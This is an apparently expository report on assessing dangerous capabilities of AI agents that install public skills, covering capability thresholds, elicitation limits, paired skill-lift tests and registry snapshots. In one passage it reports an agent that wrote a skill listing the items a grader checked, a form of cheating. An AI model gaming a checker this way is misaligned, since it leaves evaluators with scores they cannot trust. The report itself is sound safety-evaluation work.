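# Assessing the capabilities of AI agents that can install public skills, before release

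## Agents that install public skills, and what an assessment has to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act. The harness gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, some form of memory, and a loop in which it can take repeated steps until it finishes a task. Since late 2025, many agents have also been able to load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent reads when a task calls for them. Authors share skills through public registries, which agents and their users can search and install from.

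Companies that build the most advanced models test them before release to check that they cannot do certain dangerous things well enough to matter. Skills make this harder because the developer can test the agent as it is at release, but a month later the agent may be following instructions that a stranger wrote after release.

### What a skill contains

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025, and the company released it as an open standard that December. Under the standard, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which gives a name, a short description, and instructions in ordinary language for some kind of task. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

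Anthropic illustrates the format with a skill for PDF files. Its model, Claude, could already interpret PDFs well but had trouble manipulating them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill's folder contains a main file, a second file that covers only form-filling, and a Python script that extracts every field from a form. The model starts each session with only the skill's name and description. If the user then asks for a completed form, the model reads the main file, which directs it to the second file, and runs the script.

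Skills load in stages. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, says an installed skill takes up about a hundred tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, before it is used. The rest takes up none until the model opens it, and a script can run without the model reading its code. An agent can therefore keep many skills installed, and a single skill can include a book-length manual or a large program.

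*SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), treats a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as searching the web or writing a file, and a skill as a procedure. A skill has conditions for when it applies, a sequence of steps that may call several tools, a test for when to stop, and a name by which an agent can invoke it. The survey likens tools to system calls and skills to library routines.

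The contrast with a fine-tuned model matters more for testing. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training and produces a new model, which can be evaluated like any other. A skill leaves the weights alone and changes only what the model reads and which programs it can run. The developer may never learn that the skill exists. Testing a skill by itself also makes little sense. Destefanis points out that a skill is "inert text until a model reads it", so any test exercises the model and the skill together. Bundled scripts are an exception, since they are ordinary code and can be tested separately. The outcome also varies from run to run. The model may overlook a relevant skill, or read it and then ignore it.

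### How an agent comes to load a stranger's skill

Installing a skill in the OpenClaw agent takes two commands, one to search the public registry and one to install the skill. The agent picks up the new skill in its next session. According to the documentation for the registry, *ClawHub*, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old can publish there. ClawHub scans uploads and by default hides any skill that more than three users have reported. But the scans look for malicious or unsafe code, and would be unlikely to flag an honest, well-written skill that made agents much better at breaking into networks.

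Registries also serve agents from different developers. When Vercel, the software company behind the skills.sh directory, announced its installer in *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem*, people had already used it with seventeen different agents. One skill listed on skills.sh, *Find Skills*, finds and installs other skills. It applies when a user asks something like "can you do X", so an agent may search a registry even if its user has never heard of one. Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation says its Hermes agent can install skills from several public hubs, write new ones from a manual or from work it has just done, and change or delete any skill it has.

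An agent that can install public skills has an open toolset, meaning that the agent or its user can extend the toolset after release without the developer's approval. In *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) think that installing third-party skills is becoming a routine part of using agents. They also note that people have little more than popularity, rankings, the author's reputation and the documentation to guide their choice. Anthropic sensibly advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to read through any others first, but an assessor can hardly assume that everyone will do so.

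### What the assessment decides

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers assess a model to find out whether it could raise the risk of severe harm, above all through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or dangerous autonomous behavior. In advance, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add stronger safeguards or hold back the release. One example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training who want to build one of these weapons.

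Evaluators can argue in several ways that a model stays below the threshold. They can show that it scores lower than an older model that the developer has already judged safe. They can show that it does not supply an ability that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as practical laboratory skill. Or they can simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help, and measure the difference. In each case, release depends on showing that the system cannot do something dangerous. To show this for a product that thousands of people will tinker with, the developer needs an upper bound on what the system can do, whatever those people try.

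A test gives only a lower bound on what a system can do, because a system that fails a task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that there is no principled way to tell which. Their best example is old but unusually clear. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When the Naptime project ran the same model in a better harness, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If the threshold had been, say, 50%, the first team would in good faith have cleared a model that could exceed it.

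Evaluators try to narrow the gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, a better harness, fine-tuning or more computing power to bring out the most a model can do. People disagree about how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to use "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating its models. The reviewers gave this half marks because the policy did not show that the developer's effort would match that of people intent on misuse.

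One way to make the task manageable is to ask for less than an absolute ceiling. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper mostly by staff of Google DeepMind, call that ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They see developers turning to a narrower question, namely what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Barnett and Thiergart accept something similar for misuse by humans, where only the abilities that humans can elicit count. (They do not extend this to an AI system that pursues aims of its own, since it might use abilities that no evaluator had found.)

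This makes evaluators' work easier, but registries undo some of that benefit because the narrower question assumes that a novice has only a novice's resources. A novice can install an expert's skill for free in a few seconds and use part of the expert's work. Results also depend on when the test is run. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. It suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or limiting how long results remain valid.

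### Three scores for one agent

It follows that a bare statement such as "the model scores 40%" is incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, dismisses a claim that omits the elicitation behind it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by the evaluation group METR from 2024, in which, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation moved the results much more than differences between model versions did. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, harness, skills, permissions and computing budget that the evaluators tested. A compact way to write this down is

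c(m, h, S, b)

where c is the share of tasks that the system solves on average, m the model, h the harness (permissions included), S the set of skills installed, and b the budget of computing and time for each task. S may hold different skills for different tasks. Let R be the whole pool of skills available, for instance everything in a registry on a given day. Three quantities then need separate names.

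- The no-skill score is c(m, h, ∅, b), where ∅ is the empty set.
- The own-choice score is c(m, h, P, b), where P is whatever the agent itself finds in R and installs. The effort of searching comes out of b.
- The maximum is the highest value of c(m, h, S, b) over every set S that someone could assemble from R.

An agent's own-choice score can fall below its no-skill score, even though the agent is free to ignore the registry. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) let agents search 34,198 public skills, after removing those written specifically for the test tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, scored 38.4%, which was 3.0 points above its no-skill score. Two open-weight models did worse than they had without skills, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen3.5 from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues think that irrelevant skills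 misled the weaker models, which spent effort on instructions they should have ignored.

The losses are small and could be due to chance, since two percentage points is about five of the 252 runs (84 tasks, three runs each). But other evidence points in the same direction. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which skills for software projects brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse, in cases where the skill conflicted with the project's context.

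The maximum cannot drop below the no-skill score, because the empty set is one of the sets it is taken over. If every skill in the registry did harm, the best choice would be to install none, and the two scores would be equal. Adding a skill to R can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because all the earlier sets are still available. The own-choice score can fall, because each added skill is another one the agent might wrongly pick. An evaluator who tracks only the own-choice score could therefore see it fall and miss a rise in the maximum.

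A threshold decision should be based on the maximum, or at least on as much of it as a determined user could reach, because such a user can install a chosen set of skills by hand instead of relying on the agent's selection. Evaluators can't measure the maximum by trying every set, since a pool of 34,198 skills contains roughly 4 × 10²⁰ different sets of five. They can test particular sets, and each result gives a lower bound on the maximum.

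### A worked example

This example is invented, including its figures. A developer wants to release an agent that can install skills from public registries. The evaluators have 200 tasks in one dangerous domain, and the capability threshold is 60%, or 120 tasks solved. They run all 200 tasks in three configurations, with the same model, harness and budget in each. In one, the agent searches a snapshot, a dated, frozen copy of a registry. In another, it receives best-case skills, which the evaluators wrote to make it as capable as possible at this kind of task.

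| Skills | Tasks solved | Score | Distance to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 38% | 22 points |
| Agent's own choice from a snapshot | 84 | 42% | 18 points |
| Best-case skills | 108 | 54% | 6 points |

The skill lift is the difference that skills make to the agent's score when everything else is fixed. Here it is 4 points when the agent chooses its own skills and 16 points with the evaluators' skills. A developer who looked only at the top two rows would conclude that the agent's capabilities were well below a worrying level.

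The agent scored 54% with one set of skills, which one team wrote in the time it had. Somebody else might write better skills, or combine these with others to better effect, so the score does not establish the maximum. It may well be higher than anything the agent could have scored with the skills in the registry on the day of the snapshot. In that case, it is a guess at what the agent could score with skills that a capable stranger might publish later. The agent is below the threshold in all three rows, but the developer can't release it on that basis without arguing that no one will find skills that let it solve another twelve tasks.

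## Running the same tasks with and without skills

In the worked example, the agent solved 76 of 200 tasks without skills and 84 with skills it chose itself, a lift of 4 percentage points. So that only the skills differ between two such scores, evaluators use a paired design, giving the same agent the same tasks once with skills and once without.

### How a paired test works

The evaluators start by fixing the tasks, with an automatic check for each that decides whether the agent has solved it. They also fix every part of the configuration except the skills. Then they run every task without skills in a fresh copy of its environment, and again with skills in another fresh copy. Because results vary from run to run, they repeat both conditions several times and record the share of runs that passed. Finally, they subtract one share from the other for each task and average the differences:

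skill lift = (1/n) Σ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)]

Here n is the number of tasks, and p₁(t) and p₀(t) are the shares of runs that solved task t with and without skills. The result equals the difference between the two overall scores, c(m, h, S, b) − c(m, h, ∅, b). Pairing the results by task also shows which tasks had different results and makes the estimate more precise.

Studies supply skills to agents in different ways. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put skills where the agent could find them but did not mention them in the task. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began each prompt with a command that loads the whole skill. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, the prompt asks the agent to consult the skills. The no-skill runs lack that request, so some of the measured improvement could come from the wording. An evaluator who wants to know how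 the agent scores when it chooses whether to use skills should leave it to find them unaided, and one estimating the maximum score should force it to load them.

### Lift and normalized gain

Lift takes no account of where the agent started. A rise from 10% to 15% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both 5 points, but going from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining failures. Li and colleagues therefore also give the normalized gain, a measure they take from a 1998 study of physics teaching:

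normalized gain = (score with skills − score without) / (1 − score without)

In the worked example, it is 4/62 (about 6%) when the agent chooses its own skills and 16/62 (about 26%) with the evaluators' best-case skills.

The two measures can rank agents differently. In one harness, Li and colleagues found that skills raised the score of Grok 4.3 by 18.8 points and that of GPT-5.5 by only 15.8. Yet the normalized gain was 24% for Grok and 33% for GPT-5.5, which had less room to improve. Normalized gain also behaves oddly near the top of the scale, where a fall from 95% to 90% comes out as −100%. (A fall from 20% to 15% is −6%.)

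Neither measure includes the score with skills, which an evaluator has to compare with a capability threshold. With skills, GPT-5.5 scored 67.3% and Grok scored 41.7%. If the threshold were 60%, only GPT-5.5 would have crossed it, though it had the smaller lift. Neither measure shows which tasks improved and which got worse, either.

### How much of a 4-point lift could be chance

The 200 tasks in the worked example fall into four groups.

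| | Solved with skills | Failed with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without skills | 64 | 12 |
| Failed without skills | 20 | 104 |

The lift depends only on the 32 tasks whose result changed. The agent gained 20 and lost 12, for a net gain of 8 tasks, or 4 points. If u tasks go up and d go down out of n, the standard error of the lift, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is

√[u + d − (u − d)²/n] / n

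The standard error is about 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. If the evaluators had instead used one set of 200 tasks without skills and a different set of 200 with them, the same two scores would have given an interval from −5.6 to 13.6 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

The interval includes zero, but a true lift of 9 points fits the results about as well as a true lift of −1. A developer who reports "no significant effect" and then ignores the possible lift has misread the test. For a release decision, it would be more sensible to plan for the upper end of the interval.

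The evaluators also can't be sure that skills caused the 32 changes. If an agent solves a task half the time, two attempts will give different results half the time, even if skills have no effect. Sixty-four such tasks would produce about 32 changes by chance. Repeating the runs helps to separate chance changes from real effects, but three attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of three tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Li and colleagues calculate intervals as though all 261 runs in each condition (87 tasks, three times each) were independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow as a guide to performance on other tasks. They also give intervals for each score but not for the lift, so they don't use the extra precision that pairing offers.

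### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues built the most widely used test of this kind. The current version has 87 tasks in eight domains, chosen from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each task comes with skills that its contributor supplied and a script that checks the final result. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

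Every combination did better with skills. On average, the score rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a lift of 16.6 points. The table gives some of the results, including the smallest and largest lifts. The researchers calculated the lifts from unrounded scores.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Lift (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
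| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Mean of all 18 | | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

The first version, with 84 tasks and seven combinations, had found a similar average of 16.2 points.

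Skills raised pass rates most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7). In cybersecurity the gain was 18.9 points, though on only seven tasks. The ten tasks that gained most rose by an average of 67 points. In one of them, the agent must use river flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls that fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. A few lines of expert knowledge can evidently take an agent from almost never solving a task to solving it most of the time, and testing the agent only without skills would miss this.

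Skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks. Averaged over all 18 combinations, the biggest losses were only 7.4 points, but individual agents could lose far more. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* compares two models in the Codex harness on an exam-scheduling task for which the skills favor integer programming. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed all three runs without skills and timed out in all three with them, in one case after long attempts to debug the integer program. GPT-5.5 had trouble with the same method in one run, switched to a simpler one, and passed. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the same skills helped some agents and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks.

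Li and colleagues also tried having agents write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with only those skills. Scores fell below the no-skill level in all three combinations tested, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The first version had found a drop of only 1.3 points.)

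The researchers' audit suggests that the setup caused much of the trouble with model-written skills, so the poor results may not mean that models can't write useful ones. In ten of twelve audited runs with the Codex and Gemini harnesses, the agent never opened the skills. In the Claude runs, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. Some skills also contained confidently worded mistakes. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the agent wrote the skill in the environment where its work would be graded and listed the items that the checker looked for. The runs didn't test an agent that first solves a problem and then records how, as the Hermes agent can.

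### Public skills for software engineering

In the current version of their benchmark, Han and colleagues took 98 public skills for software work, matched each to a real code repository, and had a language model write ten requirements that the skill should help with. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. Each run's score is the share of automatic checks that the agent's code passes.

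The average pass rate rose from 76.6% without skills to 76.9% with them. In an earlier version, with 49 skills and about 565 task instances, it rose by 1.2%, and 39 of the skills made no difference to the pass rate.

Han and colleagues judge each skill by its ten differences, one for each requirement. If the skill does nothing, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so they count how many of the 1,024 ways of assigning the signs give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. If fewer than 5% do, they label the skill helpful or harmful. They labeled four of the 98 skills helpful and two harmful.

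But 98 tests at the 5% level could produce about five such labels by chance, and there were six. At least two of the effects look real, though the evidence for the other four is much weaker. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised scores by 17.7 points, with gains in all four combinations. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, as the requirements specified, compared with 20 of the 40 without the skill. A skill for asynchronous Python code lowered scores by 17 points, with similar losses in every combination.

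The lift here is much smaller than in SkillsBench, partly because software engineering had one of the smaller lifts even there, at 11.6 points, and partly because agents in Han and colleagues' tests already passed three quarters of the checks without skills. A skill adds little when the agent would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a skill on testing with the Vitest framework raised GPT-5.4-mini by 41 points because, without it, the model usually failed to install the software needed to run the tests. The other three combinations nearly always installed it, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. The choice of tasks and skills also affects the lift, as the criticism of SkillsBench below shows.

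### What an average near zero can hide

The run with skills scored at least 50 points higher in 122 of the 3,920 pairs and at least 50 points lower in 118, so the large changes almost cancelled out. Han and colleagues ran each condition only once, and some of the changes must be variation between runs. Still, an average gain of 0.3 points is compatible with skills greatly changing the agent's performance on a small share of tasks.

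For a safety assessment, that small share may be all that matters. Suppose that ten of the 200 tasks in the worked example test a step that experts regard as a bottleneck in building a weapon. The agent solves one of the ten without skills, and solves that one and eight more with skills. On the other 190 tasks it gains 12 and loses 12. The overall lift is still 4 points, with an interval that includes zero, but the lift on the bottleneck tasks is 80 points. Eight changes all in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation holds only if the evaluators chose the ten tasks beforehand, because anyone who searches enough subsets will find one that looks alarming. If they notice the pattern afterwards, they can check it by running those tasks again.

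Gains and losses also need different treatment, because a user can leave out a skill for any job where it makes the agent worse. In the worked example, the agent solved 96 tasks, or 48%, in at least one of the two conditions. This is a better estimate of what such a user could achieve than the 42% it scored with skills. It is somewhat too high, because a second attempt would solve some extra tasks even without skills, so it should be compared with the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of two runs without skills.

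Some losses have little to do with capability. In one of Han and colleagues' cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four files correctly without a skill and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it copied a folder name from a template and put the files in the wrong place, and 14 checks failed. An automatic checker records this as a large drop in score, but a person would simply move the files. Of the 118 pairs in which the skill lowered the score by 50 points or more, 39 involved a missing or misplaced file.

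### Withholding one skill from a set

A comparison between all skills and none doesn't reveal which skill made the difference. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, describe a method from NVIDIA called ACES that withholds a single skill and keeps everything else in place. "Everything else" includes helper skills that the tested skill depends on, and decoys, which are plausible skills for other jobs. If D is this fixed set and s the skill under test, the method measures

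c(m, h, D ∪ {s}, b) − c(m, h, D, b)

ACES can test a skill alone or among decoys. The lift reflects the skill's content in both cases, but with decoys it also reflects whether the agent picks the right skill, since the agent has others to choose from. Having more skills visible also slows the agent. In a separate test, the average run took 258 seconds with one visible skill and 1,290 seconds with 50.

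Kevin and colleagues report 947 paired cases from 58 skills and four harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were 0.213 higher on average with skills, rising in 689 cases, staying the same in 171 and falling in 87. The researchers take more care over uncertainty than most. Because many cases come from the same skill and so are not independent, they resampled whole skills instead of single cases, which widened the interval for the average gain from 0.197–0.230 to 0.190–0.235.

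The headline figure is an imperfect measure of capability because it averages six scores, one of which depends partly on whether the agent read the expected skill. This puts runs without the skill at a disadvantage, and that score rose the most. For an evaluator concerned with danger, a better measure is whether the agent achieved its goal. That score rose from 0.47 to 0.69, according to an AI judge.

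Withholding one skill at a time can also hide the effect of skills that overlap. If two skills teach the same dangerous procedure, an agent that loses one can use the other, so each will appear to provide no lift, even if the agent would fail without either. Evaluators therefore still need the comparison with no skills at all.

Lift can also shrink because the model has improved. When Kevin and colleagues kept the Codex harness but switched the model to GPT-5.5, the score without skills was much higher and the lift was smaller. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), which tests 226 skills on tasks built around what each one adds, also finds that skills help stronger models less. Yet the weakest model in SkillsBench had the smallest lift. I would not treat either pattern as a law, because a skill helps only if the model is good enough to follow it and lacks what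 it contains. A falling lift is therefore not evidence that an agent is becoming safer.

### Separating skills from the harness

Skills and harnesses can both raise an agent's score, and a developer may change both at once. The usual way to separate their effects is a factorial design, which tests every combination. With two harnesses, each run with and without skills, there are four combinations to test.

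*Resource2Skill* (Fan, Di and colleagues, 2026) covers only three of the four combinations of harness and skill library. The team built a library of skills from tutorial videos, code and articles, and tested it on jobs such as making slides, spreadsheets and 3D scenes. An AI judge scored most of the results. Averaged over four models, their own agent scored 45.0% without the library and 56.8% with it, while Codex scored 50.5% without it. The library therefore added about 12 points, and switching from their harness to Codex added about 5.5. A smaller comparison checked that the gain did not come merely from giving the model more to read. Scores were 57.3% without skills, 58.0% with randomly chosen skills and 68.9% with well-chosen ones.

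If the two effects simply added up, Codex would have scored about 62% with the library. But the library might help Codex less, because it supplies what Codex already does well, or more, because Codex makes better use of it. Statisticians call such a departure from simple addition an interaction, and measuring it requires the fourth cell.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* has all the cells, since it crosses three models with three harnesses and tests each pair with and without the SkillsBench skills. For GPT-5.5 in two of the harnesses, the results were:

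| | Without skills | With skills | Skill lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 24.1% | 43.7% | 19.5 points |
| Codex | 42.2% | 54.0% | 11.9 points |
| Advantage of Codex | 18.0 points | 10.3 points | −7.7 points |

The −7.7 is the interaction. An evaluator who started from OpenCode without skills and added the separate effects of switching to Codex and adding skills would predict 61.7% for Codex with skills. That is 7.7 points too high, but overestimating an agent's capabilities is safer than underestimating them.

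Qwen3.5-27B shows the opposite pattern. It scored 2.3% in Codex without skills. Adding skills in Codex raised the score by 4.6 points, and moving to OpenCode without skills raised it by 11.1, so adding the two gains predicts 18.0%. With both changes, it scored 24.5%. An evaluator who had tested the two changes separately would have underestimated the agent by 6.5 points.

SkillsBench reports a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in Claude Code as in OpenHands without skills (43.0% against 42.1%), but with skills the gap was 8 points. A developer who had seen only the scores without skills might reasonably have decided that the harness made no difference and tested only one.

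### Skills fitted to the tests

The main published criticism of SkillsBench is that its skills suit its tasks too well. *SkillsBench Review*, an essay on the first version, notes that contributors submitted the skills together with the tasks, and that every skill file its authors examined came from the person who wrote the task. One task asks the agent to compare a hedge fund's holdings between two quarters. Its skill includes a script for comparing holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3", the two quarters in the task. In ordinary use, an agent would have to find a skill that a stranger wrote for a related problem. The essay proposes that different people write the tasks and the skills, and that the skill's author see only a general description of the work.

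Li and colleagues say in the current version that contributors take skills from public repositories or earlier experience, and that automatic checks reject skills containing task-specific file names, numbers or answers. These measures address the crudest ways of fitting skills to the tasks. But Li and colleagues also reject tasks on which skills make no measurable difference, and their checklist for contributors requires a task to be "significantly easier with Skills", so they are in effect selecting tasks on which skills help. They also chose skills from the top quarter for quality, and acknowledge that the benchmark is "an optimistic scenario". The average gain of 16.6 points therefore can't be used to estimate what skills do for agents in general.

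Tasks can also be fitted to skills. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 real skills and graded agents partly on whether they followed the skill's preferences, such as which library to use. Scores rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points with the skills, which the paper describes as "expected by construction". Claude Opus 4.8's score for following the skill's instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0, but its score for completing the task rose only from 93.3 to 97.5, so most of the gain was a change of style. Han and colleagues also derived their requirements from the skills and found almost no gain, so fitting tasks to skills doesn't guarantee a large effect.

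The best evidence on how much of the benefit remains with public skills comes from *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, which takes the 23 SkillsBench tasks with a single skill and replaces that skill with others from public registries, excluding copies of the original. The researchers tried the public skill that a language model ranked as most relevant, and then the one that they found covered the most steps of the task.

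| Agent | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Most relevant public skill | Public skill covering most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

Averaged over the three agents, the benchmark's own skills raised scores by about 10 points, the most relevant public skills by about 5, and the public skills that covered the most steps by almost 10. On this evidence, about half of the gain depends on having a skill made for the task, and careful selection can recover most of that half. The numbers are small (a single run accounts for 1.4 points), and the researchers devised their selection method after seeing how the first candidates performed, so these results may somewhat overstate how much selection recovers. In addition, the benchmark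 kept these tasks because skills helped with them.

Fitting a skill to the tasks is a less serious fault in a release decision than in a decision about whether to install the skill. Someone intent on misuse would look for a skill that fits the job closely, or write one, so an evaluator trying to find the most an agent could do has to do the same. But the evaluator can't accept a skill that gives away the answer to a particular test, because a high score would then not show whether the agent can do the real task. One way to tell the difference is to test the agent on new tasks of the same kind, written after the skill is finished. If the skill still improves the agent's results, it has taught the agent a procedure that it can use elsewhere.

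## Testing against a frozen copy of public registries

In most of the tests above, researchers chose the skills and gave them to the agent. After release, an agent may have to find its own skills among tens of thousands in a registry, many of them irrelevant or badly written. Developers constantly add, edit and delete skills, so two evaluators who ran the same test a week apart would give the agent different skills. To avoid this, evaluators can copy the registry once and run every test against that copy.

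### Building the snapshot

Liu and colleagues built the collection of 34,198 public skills that their agents searched from listings on two sites, skills.sh and skillhub.club. They followed each listing to GitHub and downloaded the skill's whole folder, not just the main file. They kept only skills under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, which allow redistribution. Then they dropped skills with an empty name or description and removed duplicates by comparing file contents.

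The agent also needs a way to search the copy, so Liu and colleagues built two indexes, one for matching keywords and one for matching meaning. The second uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A local search program returned each skill's name, description, opening words and number of GitHub stars, and the agent could request the full main file. The agent was instructed to favor skills with more stars when several covered the same topic, so a copy with star counts from a later date could lead the same agent to different skills.

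For a release decision, evaluators should also record when the copying began and ended, the exact revision of each skill, and a hash of every file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if the file changes. A second team can use the hashes to confirm that it is testing the same skills.

Safety evaluators should hash a skill's scripts as well as its instruction files. For *SkillNet*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) started with more than 600,000 candidate skills and found duplicates by comparing folder structures and MD5 hashes of the instruction files. This is reasonable for tidying a library, but it treats two skills with the same instructions and file names as duplicates even if somebody has changed a script in one of them. A newer hash than MD5 would also be better, because an attacker can make two different files with the same MD5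 hash.

### Freezing what the skills depend on

Many skills rely on things outside their own folder. For example, a script that installs the latest versions of its software libraries may run different code next month. Evaluators can pin these dependencies by fixing the exact version of every library, and keep local copies for the agent to install.

Web services are harder to freeze. In one SkillsBench task, the agent has to find the days when rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. One of the task's skills has instructions for downloading water levels from a US Geological Survey service, and another has a web address for official flood thresholds. An agent that followed these skills in a sealed environment would fail because it had no internet connection, a problem it wouldn't have on a user's computer at home.

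If the agent's requests are predictable, evaluators can save the service's replies and play them back. Otherwise they must write a stand-in for the service or give the agent a stored copy of part of the web. In every case, they should log each request that the frozen environment could not answer and report the affected tasks separately. If an agent failed 20 of 200 tasks after such a request, its score with live services could be up to 10 percentage points higher.

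A skill could also send part of the work to another AI model over the internet. That model would add its own abilities to the agent's, and its developer might update it at any time. Evaluators would have to host a fixed version of the model, or leave the skill out and report that they did.

### How well agents search

Before testing what agents could do with the copy, Liu and colleagues tested whether search could find the right skills in it. They added SkillsBench's own skills to the pool and treated them as the correct answers for each task. They measured recall, the share of correct skills that appear among the top results, averaged over tasks. In direct search, the program used the task description as the query. In the other methods, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own queries, looked at the results and tried again.

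| Search method | Recall in top 3 | Recall in top 5 | Recall in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by meaning | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agent, by keyword | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agent, by meaning | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agent, both, names and descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agent, both, including full text | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Repeated queries helped considerably, but even the best method left about a third of the correct skills out of the top five. These figures are only a rough guide to search quality, because someone else's skill might have worked as well as the benchmark's own, and the researchers would still have counted it as a miss. They also tuned the search settings with queries based on the same tasks, so the search might do slightly worse on new ones.

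### From forced loading to public skills only

The main experiment ran each of 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each of six conditions. In the first, forced loading, which was the easiest for the agent, the researchers supplied SkillsBench's own skills and told the agent to load them all. In the second, the agent had the same skills but decided for itself whether to load them. In the third, the researchers added irrelevant skills from the copy to bring the total to five. In the fourth, the agent had to pick five skills from the whole pool, which included SkillsBench's own. The fifth was the same, but without SkillsBench's own skills in the pool. The sixth was the no-skill baseline.

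| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench's skills, forced loading | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| SkillsBench's skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Same, with irrelevant skills added | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches, SkillsBench's skills in the pool | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches, public skills only | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's score fell 17 points between the first condition and the fifth. Kimi K2.5 scored 38.5% with forced loading, 33.5% when it searched a pool containing SkillsBench's skills, and 19.8% with public skills only. With public skills only, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 each scored slightly lower than they did with no skills.

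Most of Claude's loss came before it had to search for skills. Its score fell 4.2 points when it could decide which skills to load, and another 7.7 when irrelevant skills were added. It loaded all of SkillsBench's skills in 49% of runs when no others were available, and in 31% when others were. Its score fell a further 3.4 points when it had to search, and only 1.7 more when SkillsBench's skills were removed from the pool. That last drop doesn't measure how much well-fitted skills help, because Claude was already missing many of them by then. The same removal lowered Qwen's score by 7 points and Kimi's by nearly 14.

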